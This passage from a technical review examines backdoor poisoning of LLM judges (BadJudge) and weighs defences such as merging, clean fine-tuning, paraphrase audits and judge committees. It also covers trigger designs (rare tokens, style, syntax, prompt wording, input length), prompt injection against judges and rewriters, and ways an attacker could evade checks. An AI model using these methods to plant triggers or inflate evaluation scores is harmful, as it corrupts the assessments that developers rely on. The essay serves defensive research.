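| Trigger | Triggered answers with a contradiction | Clean answers with a contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Rare token | 73.75% | 22.5% |
| Biblical style | 33.75% | 22.5% |
| Sentence structure | 57.5% | 22.5% |

The prompt in the appendix may differ from the one Tong and colleagues ran, and the model may have followed the instruction in some cases and the examples in others. Rerunning the check with corrected examples would take little effort. Until someone does, the published result is not good evidence that the method fails.

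Even at the corrected rates, the check would be a poor filter for individual answers. In the batch of 1,000, it would flag about 7 of the 10 triggered answers and 223 clean ones. But an attacker's answers are not usually scattered among honest ones. BadJudge's candidate model puts the trigger in every answer, so a leaderboard owner could compare candidates by their share of contradictions. With 80 answers each, an attacker's model with 59 contradictions would stand out from an honest one with 18. The same comparison helps ONION much less, since ONION would flag 75 answers from the attacker's model and 66 from an honest one.

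An attacker who knew about the check and had full access to the training data could defeat it by replacing the critical feedback with praise, so that the judge learned to justify the 5 as well as give it. The feedback would then match the score, though it might not match the answer.

### How much 80 prompts can show

The remaining defenses change the judge's verdicts, so the evidence consists of rates before and after each one. All of those rates come from 80 prompts. For a true rate near 45%, about the pointwise judge's clean accuracy, the 95% margin of error is

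$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.45\times0.55}{80}}\approx 0.109,$$

or about 11 points either way. When comparing two such rates, the margin grows by a factor of √2 to about 15 points. The prompts were the same each time, so a test that matched answers prompt by prompt might detect smaller differences, but it would need the individual verdicts and BadJudge reports only totals.

The margin of error shrinks near 0% and 100%. If a judge gives the attacker's score to none of 80 answers, the true rate is probably below 3.7%, since a higher rate would produce that result less than 5% of the time. The standard deviation of scores between 1 and 5 cannot exceed 2, so the margin for the difference between two means of 80 scores is at most 0.62 points.

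These margins cover only the choice of prompts. Differences between training runs add more uncertainty, and the margins do not include it.

Tong and colleagues tested the three remaining defenses only against the rare token. The results below are for the pointwise judge, with the ASR first and the mean score second.

| Judge | Minimal access | Partial access | Full access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned | 0%, 1.31 | 0%, 1.35 | 0%, 1.51 |
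| Poisoned, no defense | 1.25%, 2.33 | 25.0%, 2.96 | 93.8%, 4.90 |
| Demonstrations in the prompt | 12.5%, 3.24 | 0%, 1.59 | 75.0%, 4.65 |
| Further clean fine-tuning | 2.5%, 2.46 | 0%, 1.49 | 6.25%, 2.79 |
| Merged | 1.25%, 2.38 | 0%, 1.60 | 0%, 1.62 |

All three defenses removed the partial-access backdoor, which had worked on only a quarter of the answers. The full-access column is a better test of which defense is strongest.

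### Demonstrations in the prompt

Tong and colleagues borrowed the first of these defenses from Mo and colleagues, who used it on other language models. The defender puts five worked examples of good grading, each with its reasoning, before the answer to be scored, in the hope that the judge will imitate the reasoning and ignore the trigger. The defense requires no access to the weights, so it would also work with a judge behind an API.

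The demonstrations did little against the strong backdoor. With full access, they reduced the pointwise ASR from 93.8% to 75.0%, a larger drop than chance would explain, but the mean score only fell from 4.90 to 4.65. They also lowered clean accuracy to 25.0%, from 45.0% for the poisoned judge without them and 42.5% before poisoning. With minimal access, the demonstrations raised the ASR from 1.25% to 12.5% and the mean score by 0.91 points, and BadJudge does not explain why.

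The demonstrations had almost no effect on the attack against pairwise judges. The full-access ASR fell from 95.0% to 93.8%, a difference of one answer. Clean accuracy rose from 53.8% to 85.0%. The unpoisoned judge scored 78.75%, a difference within the margin of error. An owner who checked only clean accuracy would conclude that the demonstrations had repaired the judge, even though it still chose the attacker's answer almost every time.

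Asking the judge for more reasoning is a weak defense, probably because its poisoned training examples taught it to ignore its own feedback when choosing a score. The backdoor acts at that step, which the extra reasoning does not affect.

It is also unclear which examples each judge received in its prompt. The sample in the appendix shows a demonstration that compares two answers, followed by a query that ends in a score of 5.

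### Further fine-tuning on clean data

A neural network tends to lose some of what it learned earlier when it learns new material, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. A defender can use this by continuing to train the poisoned judge on clean grading examples until the backdoor fades. The defender doesn't have to know the trigger, but does need the model's weights and enough data known to be clean. Tong and colleagues consider the need for clean data a strong assumption, and they are right, since a developer who could verify that much data would have had less trouble with poisoning to begin with.

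The defense worked well by ASR, cutting the full-access rate from 93.8% to 6.25%. Five answers out of 80 still received a 5. The mean score shows that the backdoor had only weakened, however. It fell to 2.79, compared with 1.51 for the unpoisoned judge. Leaving out the five top scores, the other 75 answers averaged

$$\frac{80\times2.79-5\times5}{75}\approx 2.64.$$

Most of the attacker's answers therefore still scored higher than they deserved, which the ASR does not show. Merging lowered the mean score to 1.62. The two defenses' mean scores differ by much more than the margin of error, but the difference in ASR (five answers versus none) is just within it.

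Clean accuracy after fine-tuning was 35.0% with full access, 10 points below the poisoned judge and 7.5 below the unpoisoned one. Both differences could be due to chance. Clean accuracy was 41.2% with minimal access and 36.2% with partial access, also close to the unpoisoned judge's 42.5%.

BadJudge does not report how many clean examples the fine-tuning used or how long it ran. More training should remove more of the backdoor but takes more data or compute, so a result at one setting is not enough to compare fine-tuning with merging. The pairwise results omit fine-tuning, which is a serious gap because merging did worst on the pairwise judge.

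### Merging a pointwise and a pairwise judge

Developers also merge judges for reasons other than security. *Prometheus 2* (2024) describes open judges made by training one model to score single answers and another to compare pairs, then combining their weights. The model card for prometheus-eval's *prometheus 7b v2.0* lists Mistral-Instruct as the base model and 100,000 training examples from the Feedback Collection and 200,000 from the Preference Collection. The merged model can grade in both formats, and prometheus-eval reports that merging also improved its performance. In pairwise ranking, the Prometheus 2 models scored highest among the open judges compared on all four benchmarks, and at least halved the gap to proprietary models on test sets outside their training domain.

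Tong and colleagues used the same method on poisoned judges. They trained one Mistral-7B judge on Feedback-Collection and another on Preference-Collection, then averaged them with equal weights. The defense takes almost no extra work if the owner wants a judge that handles both formats, but an owner who needs only one format has to train a second judge, which took about five hours on four GPUs in these experiments.

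Merging worked as well on pointwise judging as the abstract claims. With full access, the ASR fell from 93.8% to 0, and the mean score fell from 4.90 to 1.62, close to the 1.51 from the unpoisoned judge and the 1.61 that GPT-4o-mini gave the same answers. Clean accuracy was 53.8% after merging, compared with 45.0% for the poisoned judge and 42.5% before poisoning. Neither gain exceeds the margin of error, so the results show no visible harm to pointwise accuracy but don't establish an improvement.

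The minimal-access result is less encouraging because merging did not reduce the score inflation. The poisoned judge's mean score was a full point too high at 2.33, and it was 2.38 after merging. The ASR was 1.25% both before and after. Clean accuracy fell from 55.0% to 35.0%, which is significantly below the poisoned judge's unusually high figure but not significantly below the unpoisoned judge's 42.5%.

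For pairwise judging, the ASR comes first in each cell and the clean accuracy second.

| Judge | Minimal access | Partial access | Full access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned | 18.8%, 78.75% | 27.5%, 78.75% | 22.5%, 78.75% |
| Poisoned, no defense | 31.2%, 65.0% | 25.0%, 43.8% | 95.0%, 53.8% |
| Demonstrations in the prompt | 32.5%, 82.5% | 27.5%, 73.8% | 93.8%, 85.0% |
| Merged | 46.2%, 68.8% | 12.5%, 68.8% | 58.8%, 56.2% |

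When the attacker had full access, merging cut the attacker's win rate from 95.0% to 58.8%. The unpoisoned judge chose the attacker's answer 22.5% of the time, so merging removed about half of the 72.5 points the attack had added. The remaining 36.3 points are far larger than the margin of error.

Part of the drop may come from the merged judge choosing more randomly, rather than from a weaker backdoor. A pairwise judge that chose at random would prefer the attacker's answer half the time and agree with the reference half the time. The merged judge's rates were 58.8% and 56.2%, respectively, both within 11 points of 50%, so the data cannot distinguish it from a random judge. Its clean accuracy was no better than the poisoned judge's and 22.5 points below the unpoisoned judge's, which is a significant loss. The claim that merging preserves accuracy depends on using the poisoned judge as the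 baseline, but an owner would want to know how the repaired judge compares with one that was never poisoned.

With minimal access, the attacker's win rate rose from 31.2% to 46.2% after merging. This 15-point increase is right at the margin of error and could be due to chance. But the merged judge's rate is also 27.5 points above the unpoisoned judge's 18.8%, a gap that chance does not easily explain. With partial access, the rate fell from 25.0% to 12.5%, but the attack had not worked there, so the drop is weak evidence about the defense. Merging did raise accuracy in that setting from 43.8% to 68.8%.

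BadJudge does not report which answer the judge saw first. In the training sample it prints, the triggered answer is A and the verdict is A. If the attacker's answer also came first in every test, a judge that generally prefers the first answer would favor it even without the trigger "cf". Repeating each comparison with the answers swapped would separate this preference from the trigger's effect.

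### Why merging might work

Tong and colleagues give two explanations for the pointwise success. The one in their paper relies on work by Zhang and colleagues, who found that a backdoor weakens as the compromised model's share of the merge shrinks. At a share of zero the backdoor would be gone, but only if the other model is clean, and Tong and colleagues say that both of their judges were poisoned. They conclude that equal shares are the best compromise, but they report no results for other shares.

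On the poster they offer an explanation that does allow for two poisoned judges. Training is partly random, so the two backdoors should end up in different weights, and averaging should blunt both of them. To see what this requires, write each judge as the base model θ₀ plus a change u that carries grading skill and a change b that carries the backdoor. This treats the two as separable, which is a simplification. The merged model is then

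$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\theta_0+\tfrac{1}{2}(u_A+u_B)+\tfrac{1}{2}(b_A+b_B)$$

If the two backdoors lie in the same direction, their average is as strong as either one. If they lie in unrelated directions, each survives at half strength. The same is true of the two judges' grading skills, so the explanation must also account for why a backdoor fails at half strength and a grading skill does not. One possibility is that the judges share much of their grading skill, so the weight changes behind it reinforce each other when averaged. BadJudge does not report how similar the weight changes were, but anyone with both judges' weights could compute this.

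Another possible explanation is the format of the verdicts. The pointwise judge learned to write "5" after "cf", while the pairwise judge learned to name the triggered answer as the winner. When the merged model produces a score, the pairwise backdoor does not push it toward "5". The pairwise judge may therefore act as a clean partner even though it is poisoned, which would reconcile the results with the account of Zhang and colleagues.

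By the same logic, the pointwise judge should act as the clean model when the merged model compares two answers, so the pairwise ASR should also have dropped to the unpoisoned level, but it stayed 36 points higher. Perhaps a weakened backdoor can still change a choice between two answers but cannot raise a weak answer's score from a 1 or 2 to a 5. But a weakened pointwise backdoor should still have inflated the mean score somewhat, and there was almost no inflation.

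Tong and colleagues present merging as a way to get one model that grades in both formats, which implies that both sets of results come from the same merged judges. If so, the backdoor remained in the full-access model. The trigger "cf" did not affect the model's scores for single answers but may still have affected its comparisons between two. Testing a repaired judge in only one format could therefore miss a backdoor that an attacker can trigger in the other.

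BadJudge lacks two controls that would help to separate these explanations. Merging two clean judges would show how much accuracy the pairwise format loses to merging alone. Merging one poisoned judge with one clean one would show whether the second poisoned judge makes any difference. The merging tests also leave out the biblical-style and sentence-structure triggers, although with full access both drew a 5 from the pointwise judge most of the time. They do not cover Qwen or Llama judges, poisoning rates other than 10%, or "cf" in the instruction or the rubric.

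## Paraphrasing and normalizing the text before it is scored

A defender who lacks the weights that merging requires can still change what the judge reads, by paraphrasing the candidate text or normalizing it.

In BadJudge, Tong and colleagues tested six defenses but not paraphrasing, so they did not measure how much it would lower a poisoned judge's scores. Other researchers have tested text-altering defenses on backdoored classifiers and on clean judges under attack, but those results apply only partly to poisoned judges.

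### Scoring the rewrite and comparing it with the original

The basic procedure has two steps, and a third turns it into a test.

1. A rewriting model receives the candidate text with an instruction to keep the meaning and change the wording.
2. The judge scores the rewrite with its usual instruction, reference answer and rubric.
3. Optionally, the judge also scores the original, and the defender compares the two scores.

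A defender who stops after the second step uses the rewrite's score as the answer's score. In the third step, the defender looks for evidence of a trigger. If an answer loses most of its score when only its wording changes, the score probably came from the wording.

Suppose an answer scores 5, and three rewrites of it score 2, 2 and 1. With J for the judge, y for the original and r₁ to r_k for the k rewrites, the gap is

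$$G = J(y)-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}J(r_i) = 5-\frac{2+2+1}{3}\approx 3.3$$

An honest answer that deserves its 5 might score 5, 4 and 4 after rewriting, a mean about 0.7 below its original score. Three rewrites are better than one because a single rewrite may keep the trigger by accident or spoil a good answer. Using the median also limits the effect of a surviving trigger. If one rewrite kept the trigger and the scores were 5, 2 and 1, the mean would be 2.7 but the median would be 2.

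The defender has to find out how large a gap is normal, for example by running the procedure on answers from a trusted source and setting the alarm at a gap that only 5% of them exceed. The gap also depends on how good the answer was. An answer that deserves a 1 can fall by four points, but one that deserves a 4 can fall by only one, which ordinary variation might hide. The candidate model in BadJudge deserved about 1.6 on average, so it would have been easy to catch.

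Averaging over many answers makes the test more sensitive. If the gaps for one model have a standard deviation of 1 point, the average over 80 answers has a standard error of 1/√80, or about 0.11. A model that puts the trigger in every answer would have a far larger average gap than the others. But an attacker could use the trigger in only a few answers and, if the alarm is set 0.3 points above the normal average, raise the model's mean score by about 0.3 without setting it off. Anand found a median improvement of 0.28 in published papers, so the test would prevent large inflation but could miss enough to decide a close ranking.

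If the attacker wants a competitor to score badly, the gap reverses and the rewrites score higher than the original. In pairwise judging, the defender rewrites both answers and checks whether the winner changes. Rewriting only one would give it the rewriter's polish, which clean judges may reward.

### What a perfect rewriter could restore

Rewriting the input does not change the judge's weights. Even if rewriting removed the trigger and changed nothing else, a poisoned judge would still score the answer. Rewriting could therefore at best restore accuracy to roughly the poisoned judge's accuracy on clean inputs.

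That would be enough for BadJudge's pointwise judge with the rare-token trigger and full access, which graded trigger-free answers about as well as before poisoning. It would help less with the judges that lost most of their clean accuracy, such as the one with the sentence-structure trigger and full access. Rewriting might lower the attacker's inflated scores, but that judge would still grade little better than chance.

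Rewriting would also do little for the pairwise judge poisoned with the same access and the rare token, because the attack had cut its clean accuracy to near 50%. Even if rewriting stopped the judge from favoring the attacker, its verdicts would still be close to chance.

### What a rewrite should do to each kind of trigger

A rare token is the easiest trigger to remove by paraphrasing, because a rewriter will usually drop it. Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) give some indirect support for this in *MetaBackdoor*. They backdoored a classifier with the trigger "cf" and used Integrated Gradients, which estimates how much each token contributed to a prediction. Most of the weight fell on "cf", so deleting it should remove the main basis for the prediction. However, a defender who tells the rewriter to copy names and codes exactly, to protect honest answers, may also preserve an odd string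 that looks like one.

A trigger based on sentence structure should usually disappear too, because the rewriter chooses its own structure. *Prompt as Triggers for Backdoor Attack* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the film-review fragment "and it's a lousy one at that" becomes "when it comes, it's a bad thing". A rewriter asked for plain English would probably write something like "it's bad". But English speakers often put a subordinate clause first, so a rewriter will sometimes keep the structure or produce it by chance.

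A defense that imposes one fixed structure carries a further risk. SCPD, one of the defenses Zhao and colleagues chose to test, rewrites every input to follow a chosen syntactic template. They credit both SCPD and the structural attack to the same 2021 work by Qi and colleagues. If the defender happened to choose the attacker's template, the defense would insert the trigger into every honest answer.

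Whether a style trigger survives paraphrasing depends on the instruction. A model asked only to paraphrase may keep the original tone, so a biblical answer could stay biblical. A model asked for plain modern prose would drop "the whole armour of God", but it would also remove any distinctive style from honest answers.

Rewriting software also has a style, which an attacker can use as a trigger. BTBkd, a 2022 attack by Chen and colleagues, uses back-translation, which means translating a text into another language and back. The attacker leaves the labels correct, and the model learns to recognize the phrasing that back-translation produces. Zhao and colleagues list its ASR against BERT as 80.0% on film reviews, 93.2% on a dataset for detecting offensive language and 71.6% on news topics. A defender who back-translated every answer before judging might therefore trigger such a backdoor for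 all the candidates, if the defender's translator and the attacker's left similar traces. Comparing the rewrites' scores with the originals' would expose this, because the rewrites would score higher.

Triggers based on length or meaning are harder to remove, because a paraphrase normally keeps both. If a judge had learned to reward a topic, an opinion or an ordinary-sounding request, a faithful rewrite would keep the trigger. Zhao and colleagues tested a trigger made of ordinary language, and Wen and colleagues tested one based only on length.

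### Ordinary language as the trigger: ProAttack

ProAttack, an attack by Zhao and colleagues, uses the prompt itself as the trigger. A prompt-based classifier receives a question such as "What is the sentiment of the following sentence?" together with the text. The attacker uses one wording of the question for some training examples from the target class and a different wording for all the others. Every label stays correct and every sentence reads naturally. The model learns to associate the first wording with the target class, whatever text follows it.

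On BERT, ProAttack reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% on film reviews and offensive language and 99.5% on news topics. Clean accuracy stayed within 0.3 points of that of a model trained with ordinary prompts. Help Net Security's *A nearly undetectable LLM attack needs only a handful of poisoned samples* reports that as few as six poisoned examples were enough in some tests with little training data. The attack also works on text generation. Nanyang Technological University's *Sneakier way to induce AI models into giving wrong answers* (2025) reports that a backdoored model for summarizing radiology reports wrongly responded "no treatment needed" 78 to 81% of the time when the trigger was present.

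A journal version of the study, published in 2025, tested four existing defenses: ONION, SCPD, back-translation and fine-pruning, which alters the model rather than the text. Help Net Security reports that none consistently eliminated the attack across all the datasets. Some lowered the ASR on certain benchmarks but left other datasets largely unprotected or reduced accuracy on clean data. SCPD and back-translation both rewrite the text, so the result is direct evidence against relying on a rewrite to remove a trigger made of normal language.

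NTU reports that 97 to 100% of ProAttack's manipulations got through in one test and 21 to 85% in another, but it doesn't name the defenses used. The second range is wide enough that a defense could look useful on one dataset and nearly useless on another. Neither range can be attributed to back-translation, so its success rate is unclear.

The defense that worked best changed the training method, not the text. The researchers fine-tuned with LoRA, a technique that updates only a small set of added parameters, and the attack success rate (ASR) fell substantially. Help Net Security notes that they designed this defense for attacks with correct labels and that it depends on keeping the number of updated parameters low. It may not work well against other attacks. Wen and colleagues, whose attack changes the labels, trained with LoRA at three settings and measured an ASR of 100% at each.

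In a judge, ProAttack's trigger could be a particular wording of the rubric, which rewriting the candidate text would not remove. The attack would work only if the judge's owner used the attacker's wording. That is possible, since Zhao Shuai, the study's first author, told Help Net Security that users often adopt shared prompt templates. Rewriting the rubric at least takes little work, since the owner does it only once, and a person can check that the new version sets the same standard.

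If the attacker's candidate model instead put an ordinary phrase into its answers, the trigger would at least be in the text being rewritten. The ProAttack results suggest that rewriting would sometimes work, but the defender would have trouble predicting when.

### Length as the trigger: MetaBackdoor

Wen and colleagues planted backdoors triggered by the length of the input. A Transformer, the design behind current language models, needs each token's position to tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". The model can therefore detect how long its input is, and training can attach a behavior to that length. The attacker collects natural texts that meet a length condition, such as at least 90 tokens, and changes their labels without inserting anything into the texts.

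The tests covered four open models of about four to seven billion parameters, which were classifiers and chat models, not judges. On news topics, ASR was above 96% for every length condition tested (at or above a threshold, within a band, or at one exact length). Clean accuracy barely changed, going from 91.68% to 91.01% in one Gemma model. With only 90 poisoned examples, ASR averaged 91.4%.

One experiment shows that position numbers, not words, activated the backdoor. The researchers gave the backdoored Gemma model short inputs of 30 to 60 tokens, well below the 90-token trigger, and changed only the tokens' position numbers. With normal numbering, the model chose the attacker's label 24.2% of the time, its natural rate. The rate rose to 81.7% when they doubled the spacing between positions and to 100% when they tripled it.

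Wen and colleagues then ran ONION, which deletes words that make a text less predictable. Before this filtering, inputs averaged 100 tokens and the attack success rate (ASR) was 100%. The results below are for three thresholds, from mildest to most aggressive.

| ONION threshold | Average length after | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 98.4 tokens | 98.9% |
| −5 | 95.8 tokens | 95.8% |
| −2 | 89.9 tokens | 90.5% |

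The attack success rate fell only because the inputs got shorter, and it fell slowly. If the trigger threshold was 90 tokens, as in Wen and colleagues' other defense tests, an average length of 89.9 should have put many inputs below it, yet nine in ten still activated the backdoor. This fits their finding that inputs a few tokens short of the threshold still partly activate the behavior. They did not test paraphrasing, but a rewrite of about the same length should do no better than ONION. To work, a paraphrase would have to make the answer much shorter.

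Some ways of altering the text could activate a backdoor that is triggered by length. The detector STRIP mixes unrelated text into copies of the input and checks whether the model's predictions still vary. This added about 60 tokens to each copy. For inputs of 65 to 70 tokens, the added text pushed the copies past the trigger length, and the variation in the backdoored model's predictions fell almost to zero. STRIP uses this effect to find the backdoor, but a rewriter that padded short answers could activate the backdoor by mistake. Re-tokenization could do the same because it splits words into more pieces, which raises the token count.

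An attacker would gain less from a length trigger in a judge than these success rates suggest, because the judge would also reward honest candidates that write long answers. The length of the judge's input also depends on the instruction, reference answer and rubric, which the candidate model does not control. Wen and colleagues built a more selective version that fires only when the input contains "cf" and is long enough. A rewrite that removed "cf" should disable it.

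They also suggest testing a model on versions of the same text at different lengths and looking for an abrupt change in its behavior. To test a judge this way, a rewriter could produce a short, a medium and a long version of an answer. Clean judges may also prefer wordier answers, so the defender should look for a sudden jump in score and ignore a steady rise. The jump can occur within a narrow range of lengths. In an experiment where the backdoor made a model reveal its hidden instructions once the input reached 64 tokens, the rate of disclosure rose from 15% at 60 tokens to 100% at 67. The versions would have to fall on both sides of that range to show the jump, so the defender would need several lengths spaced widely apart.

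### Re-tokenization against attacks on clean judges

*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) has the most direct measurements of normalization in judges. Its framework, RobustJudge, tests 15 attacks and 7 defenses on LLM judges. The judges have no backdoors, and the attacks work through the candidate text, for instance by imitating instructions or supplying fake reasoning for a high score.

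Li and colleagues tested one form of normalization, re-tokenization, which splits the same words into different tokens before the judge reads them. They compared it with three defenses that change the prompt: delimiters around the candidate text, a "sandwich" that repeats the task after that text, and extra instructions. They averaged the results over all 15 attacks on answers to translation tasks.

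| Defense | ASR | Mean score change |
|---|---|---|
| Re-tokenization | 16.7% | +0.074 |
| Delimiters | 60.7% | −0.216 |
| Sandwich | 63.3% | −0.198 |
| Extra instructions | 61.3% | −0.245 |

Without a defense, the ASR averaged about 60%, so only re-tokenization helped by this measure. With re-tokenization, the ASR averaged 4.6% across 13 of the attacks, but it was 100% for the Combined Attack, which strings several manipulations together and succeeds if any one of them works, and 90% for an attack named Empty. An attacker who knew about the defense would pick one of the two attacks that still worked.

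RobustJudge also defines ASR differently from BadJudge, counting an attack as successful if the score rises at all after subtracting any measured change in text quality. The last column of the table gives the score change before that subtraction, on a scale where 1 means ten points. By this measure, re-tokenization did worst of the four defenses and was the only one under which the average score rose. The subtraction reverses the order, lowering the average score change by 0.44 for re-tokenization and raising it by 0.29 for delimiters, although both defenses faced the same 15 attacks. The quality of a translation should not depend that much on which defense follows it, so the ranking is less certain than the ASR figures suggest.

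Re-tokenization might break a backdoor triggered by "cf" if the judge learned to react to that particular token. It keeps every word in order, so it should do little against a trigger that is a style, a sentence structure or an ordinary phrase. Li and colleagues, citing earlier work, warn that it can also make a judge less accurate on honest text, but they did not measure this.

Simpler cleaning has fewer drawbacks. Deleting invisible characters, which some backdoor attacks use as triggers, changes nothing that a human reader would see. Stripping headings, bold type and lists removes any trigger hidden in the formatting, but it penalizes an honest candidate that was asked for a well-organized document. A defender could delete invisible characters from every answer and strip formatting only for tasks where layout doesn't matter.

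### The fairness objection

Tong and colleagues reject rewriting answers before scoring because a judge should grade style as well as meaning, and changing the text could "unfairly corrupt benign inputs". They also say that editing honest answers on suspicion may be unethical.

This objection concerns both accuracy and fairness. Accuracy suffers if the rewrite removes what the judge should grade, as can happen when a user asked for a poem, a formal letter or an answer of exactly 50 words. This matters less for factual questions, where wording is mostly a distraction and even clean judges pay too much attention to it. Removing differences in style might then improve the verdicts.

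Paraphrasing may be unfair to honest candidates because they are graded on words they did not write. Even when every answer is rewritten, models with clumsy prose benefit and models with excellent prose lose their advantage. The ranking would then favor models whose answers remain good after rewriting, which may not be the ones that users prefer.

Merging, the defense Tong and colleagues recommend, also harms honest candidates, since their merged pairwise judge was much less accurate on trigger-free answers than the unpoisoned one. If changing the grades of honest answers makes a defense unacceptable, then pairwise merging is unacceptable too. It would be better to compare defenses by how many verdicts on honest answers each one changes.

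Tripathi and colleagues found that persuasive rewrites flipped clean judges' verdicts far more often when the judges compared answers in pairs than when they scored each answer separately, which suggests that rewriting is riskier for pairwise judging. A neutral paraphrase should flip fewer verdicts under either method. An owner can measure the effect of rewriting by running a trusted judge on a few hundred honest answers before and after rewriting, and scoring the originals twice to see how much the judge varies by itself.

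### Rewriters that help, harm or cheat

Language models tend to fix grammar, fill in missing steps and sometimes correct facts when they paraphrase, so the judge grades the rewriter's work. This raises the scores of weak answers more than strong ones, which makes candidates harder to tell apart. It also makes triggers harder to detect by comparing scores before and after paraphrasing. Suppose an answer deserves a 2 but gets a 5 because of its trigger. If the rewriter removes the trigger but also improves the answer to a 3, the score drops by two points instead of three. Telling the rewriter to keep mistakes would help, but the defender has to check that it complies, for example by giving it answers with known errors.

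General paraphrasers are not safe for code and mathematics, because changing one symbol can make a correct program or proof wrong. Judges of code need a defense just as much, though. In Li and colleagues' code-translation tests, the Combined Attack succeeded 83 to 93% of the time on four clean judges. A defender can strip a program's comments and run it through an automatic formatter, which changes spacing and layout but not behavior. A trigger in a variable name would survive both steps. Renaming variables consistently would remove it, but the program would lose names that make it readable, and a judge may reasonably reward readability.

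Many answers mix prose with code. If the rewriter paraphrases only the prose, an attacker can put the trigger in the code. For these tasks, running the program against tests is more dependable than any rewrite, since a trigger cannot make a wrong program pass.

Comparing k rewrites of an answer with the original takes k calls to the rewriter and k + 1 calls to the judge, so three rewrites take seven calls instead of one. That is manageable for an 80-prompt benchmark (560 calls instead of 80), but harder to justify when a judge supplies millions of scores for training another model.

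The rewriter is also a language model that someone could have poisoned. An attacker who controls both the rewriter and the judge could train the rewriter to leave the trigger in place or add it to particular answers. Poisoning both models is harder than poisoning one, but less so if the owner downloads them from the same source or fine-tunes them on the same public data. Using a rewriter from another company, trained on different data, lowers the risk.

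A clean rewriter is also vulnerable because it processes text the attacker wrote. Instructions hidden in the answer might make it copy the text or add praise. In the main comparison by Li and colleagues, the Combined Attack raised scores in at least 90% of cases on all five clean judges, including a 70-billion-parameter model, and a rewriter built on a similar model may be just as vulnerable. The defender can catch simple copying by measuring how many words the rewrite shares with the original and sending back any text that has hardly changed.

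### Using rewrites only as an audit

Most of these drawbacks arise because the rewrite's score counts. A defender can instead keep the judge's score for the original and use the rewrites only to look for suspicious gaps between scores. An honest candidate is then graded on its own words unless the audit flags it, and a flag can lead to a human review or a second judge rather than an automatic penalty. This answers much of the fairness objection. It also reduces the damage when a rewriter spoils a poem, since the spoiled version only triggers a review.

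An audit also needs fewer model calls, because the defender can check only a sample of answers. In BadJudge, the model that produced the triggered answers used the trigger every time, so a small sample from each candidate would be enough to detect the trigger. Auditing one answer in 50 with three rewrites adds six calls for that answer, which raises the total number of calls by 12%. A sample will miss an attacker who rarely uses the trigger, but that attacker also gains less.

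The audit still works only if the rewrite removes the trigger. It would probably catch a rare-token trigger, might catch one based on style or structure, and would fail against one based on meaning. Varying the rewriting model, target style and length helps, because an attacker who planted the backdoor months earlier cannot know which rewrites the trigger has to survive. Varying the rewriter would also expose a backdoor that responds to one rewriter's phrasing, because the judge's scores would differ between rewriters.

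## Several prompts or several judges

A committee combines several verdicts on the candidate text and, unlike paraphrasing, leaves that text unchanged. The verdicts can come from one judge given several prompts or from several judges, but only a committee of several judges can include weights that the attacker did not poison.

### Several prompts to one judge

A defender could ask one judge to grade an answer under three differently worded rubrics and keep the median score. This makes some sense against prompt injection, because an injected command that overrides one wording may fail against another. There is little evidence that it works, though, since the three prompt changes that Li and colleagues tested on clean judges did not lower the average attack success rate (ASR).

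A backdoor's link between the trigger and a top score is in the judge's weights, which stay the same under every prompt, so the backdoor does not have to override anything in the prompt. Tong and colleagues added worked examples to their poisoned judges' prompts, but these did little against the strongest backdoor.

Voting over prompts can even help the attacker. Suppose the backdoor produces a 5 with probability p under each prompt, independently. The median of three scores is 5 if at least two of them are 5, which happens with probability

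$$3p^2-2p^3$$

For the full-access pointwise judge, p was 0.938 and the formula gives 0.989. For the partial-access judge, p was 0.25 and the formula gives 0.156. Voting would therefore strengthen a backdoor that usually works and weaken one that usually fails. In practice, the three verdicts would be closely related because the same model would produce them from the same answer, so the result would be closer to p.

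Asking a clean judge again also produces little variety. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 vision-language models as judges of computer-use agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by operating a computer. Rerunning a judge on the same input, with some randomness in its output, changed 6 to 9% of its verdicts. Showing it different screenshots changed no more than that (5 to 7%). Removing the agent's written thoughts and actions changed 22.7% of verdicts but lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average. A defender can therefore get more varied verdicts from one judge by hiding part of the evidence, but they will be less accurate.

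Different prompts help when the trigger is in the prompt. If the owner writes three scoring rubrics separately and only one contains the trigger "cf", the one inflated score will not change the median much.

### How far one poisoned judge can move the result

Suppose five judges grade an answer that deserves a 2, and every poisoned judge among them gives it a 5.

| Poisoned judges | Scores | Mean | Median |
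|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 5 | 2.6 | 2 |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2, 5, 5 | 3.2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2, 2, 5, 5, 5 | 3.8 | 5 |

Each poisoned judge adds 0.6 points to the mean. The median does not change until a third judge is poisoned, and then the attacker gets the full score of 5. The median is a better rule than the mean only when poisoned judges are a minority.

Honest judges rarely agree this closely. If four of them give 1, 2, 3 and 4, their median is 2.5, and a poisoned fifth judge raises it to 3. A committee with an even number of judges also withstands no more poisoned judges than a committee with one fewer member. Two poisoned judges can raise the median in a committee of four, just as they can in a committee of three. For example, scores of 2, 2, 5 and 5 have a median of 3.5.

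Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *RoPoLL*, worked out how corrupted scores affect the mean. Say that judge i gives a corrupted score with probability αᵢ, that its corrupted scores average μᵢ, and that the right score is y. The mean of N judges is then wrong, on average, by

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_i(\mu_i-y)$$

Averaging scores across N judges does not reduce the expected inflation, because the expected total inflation also grows with N. If each judge has a 10% chance of carrying the backdoor and a backdoored judge adds three points, the expected inflation is 0.3 points whether there is one judge, three or thirty. Averaging makes large distortions rarer and small ones more common.

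Acharya and colleagues also prove that the mean's error can grow without limit, however many judges there are. That proof relies on scores far outside the normal range. On a scale of 1 to 5, the owner's software can reject a score of 40, and one judge in five can then move the mean by at most 0.8 points.

In pairwise judging, a committee of judges decides by majority vote. According to a theorem in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, if more than half of the judges would give the same verdict no matter which permitted changes the attacker makes to the text, the committee will give that verdict too. A single backdoored judge cannot overturn such a majority, but it can decide close votes.

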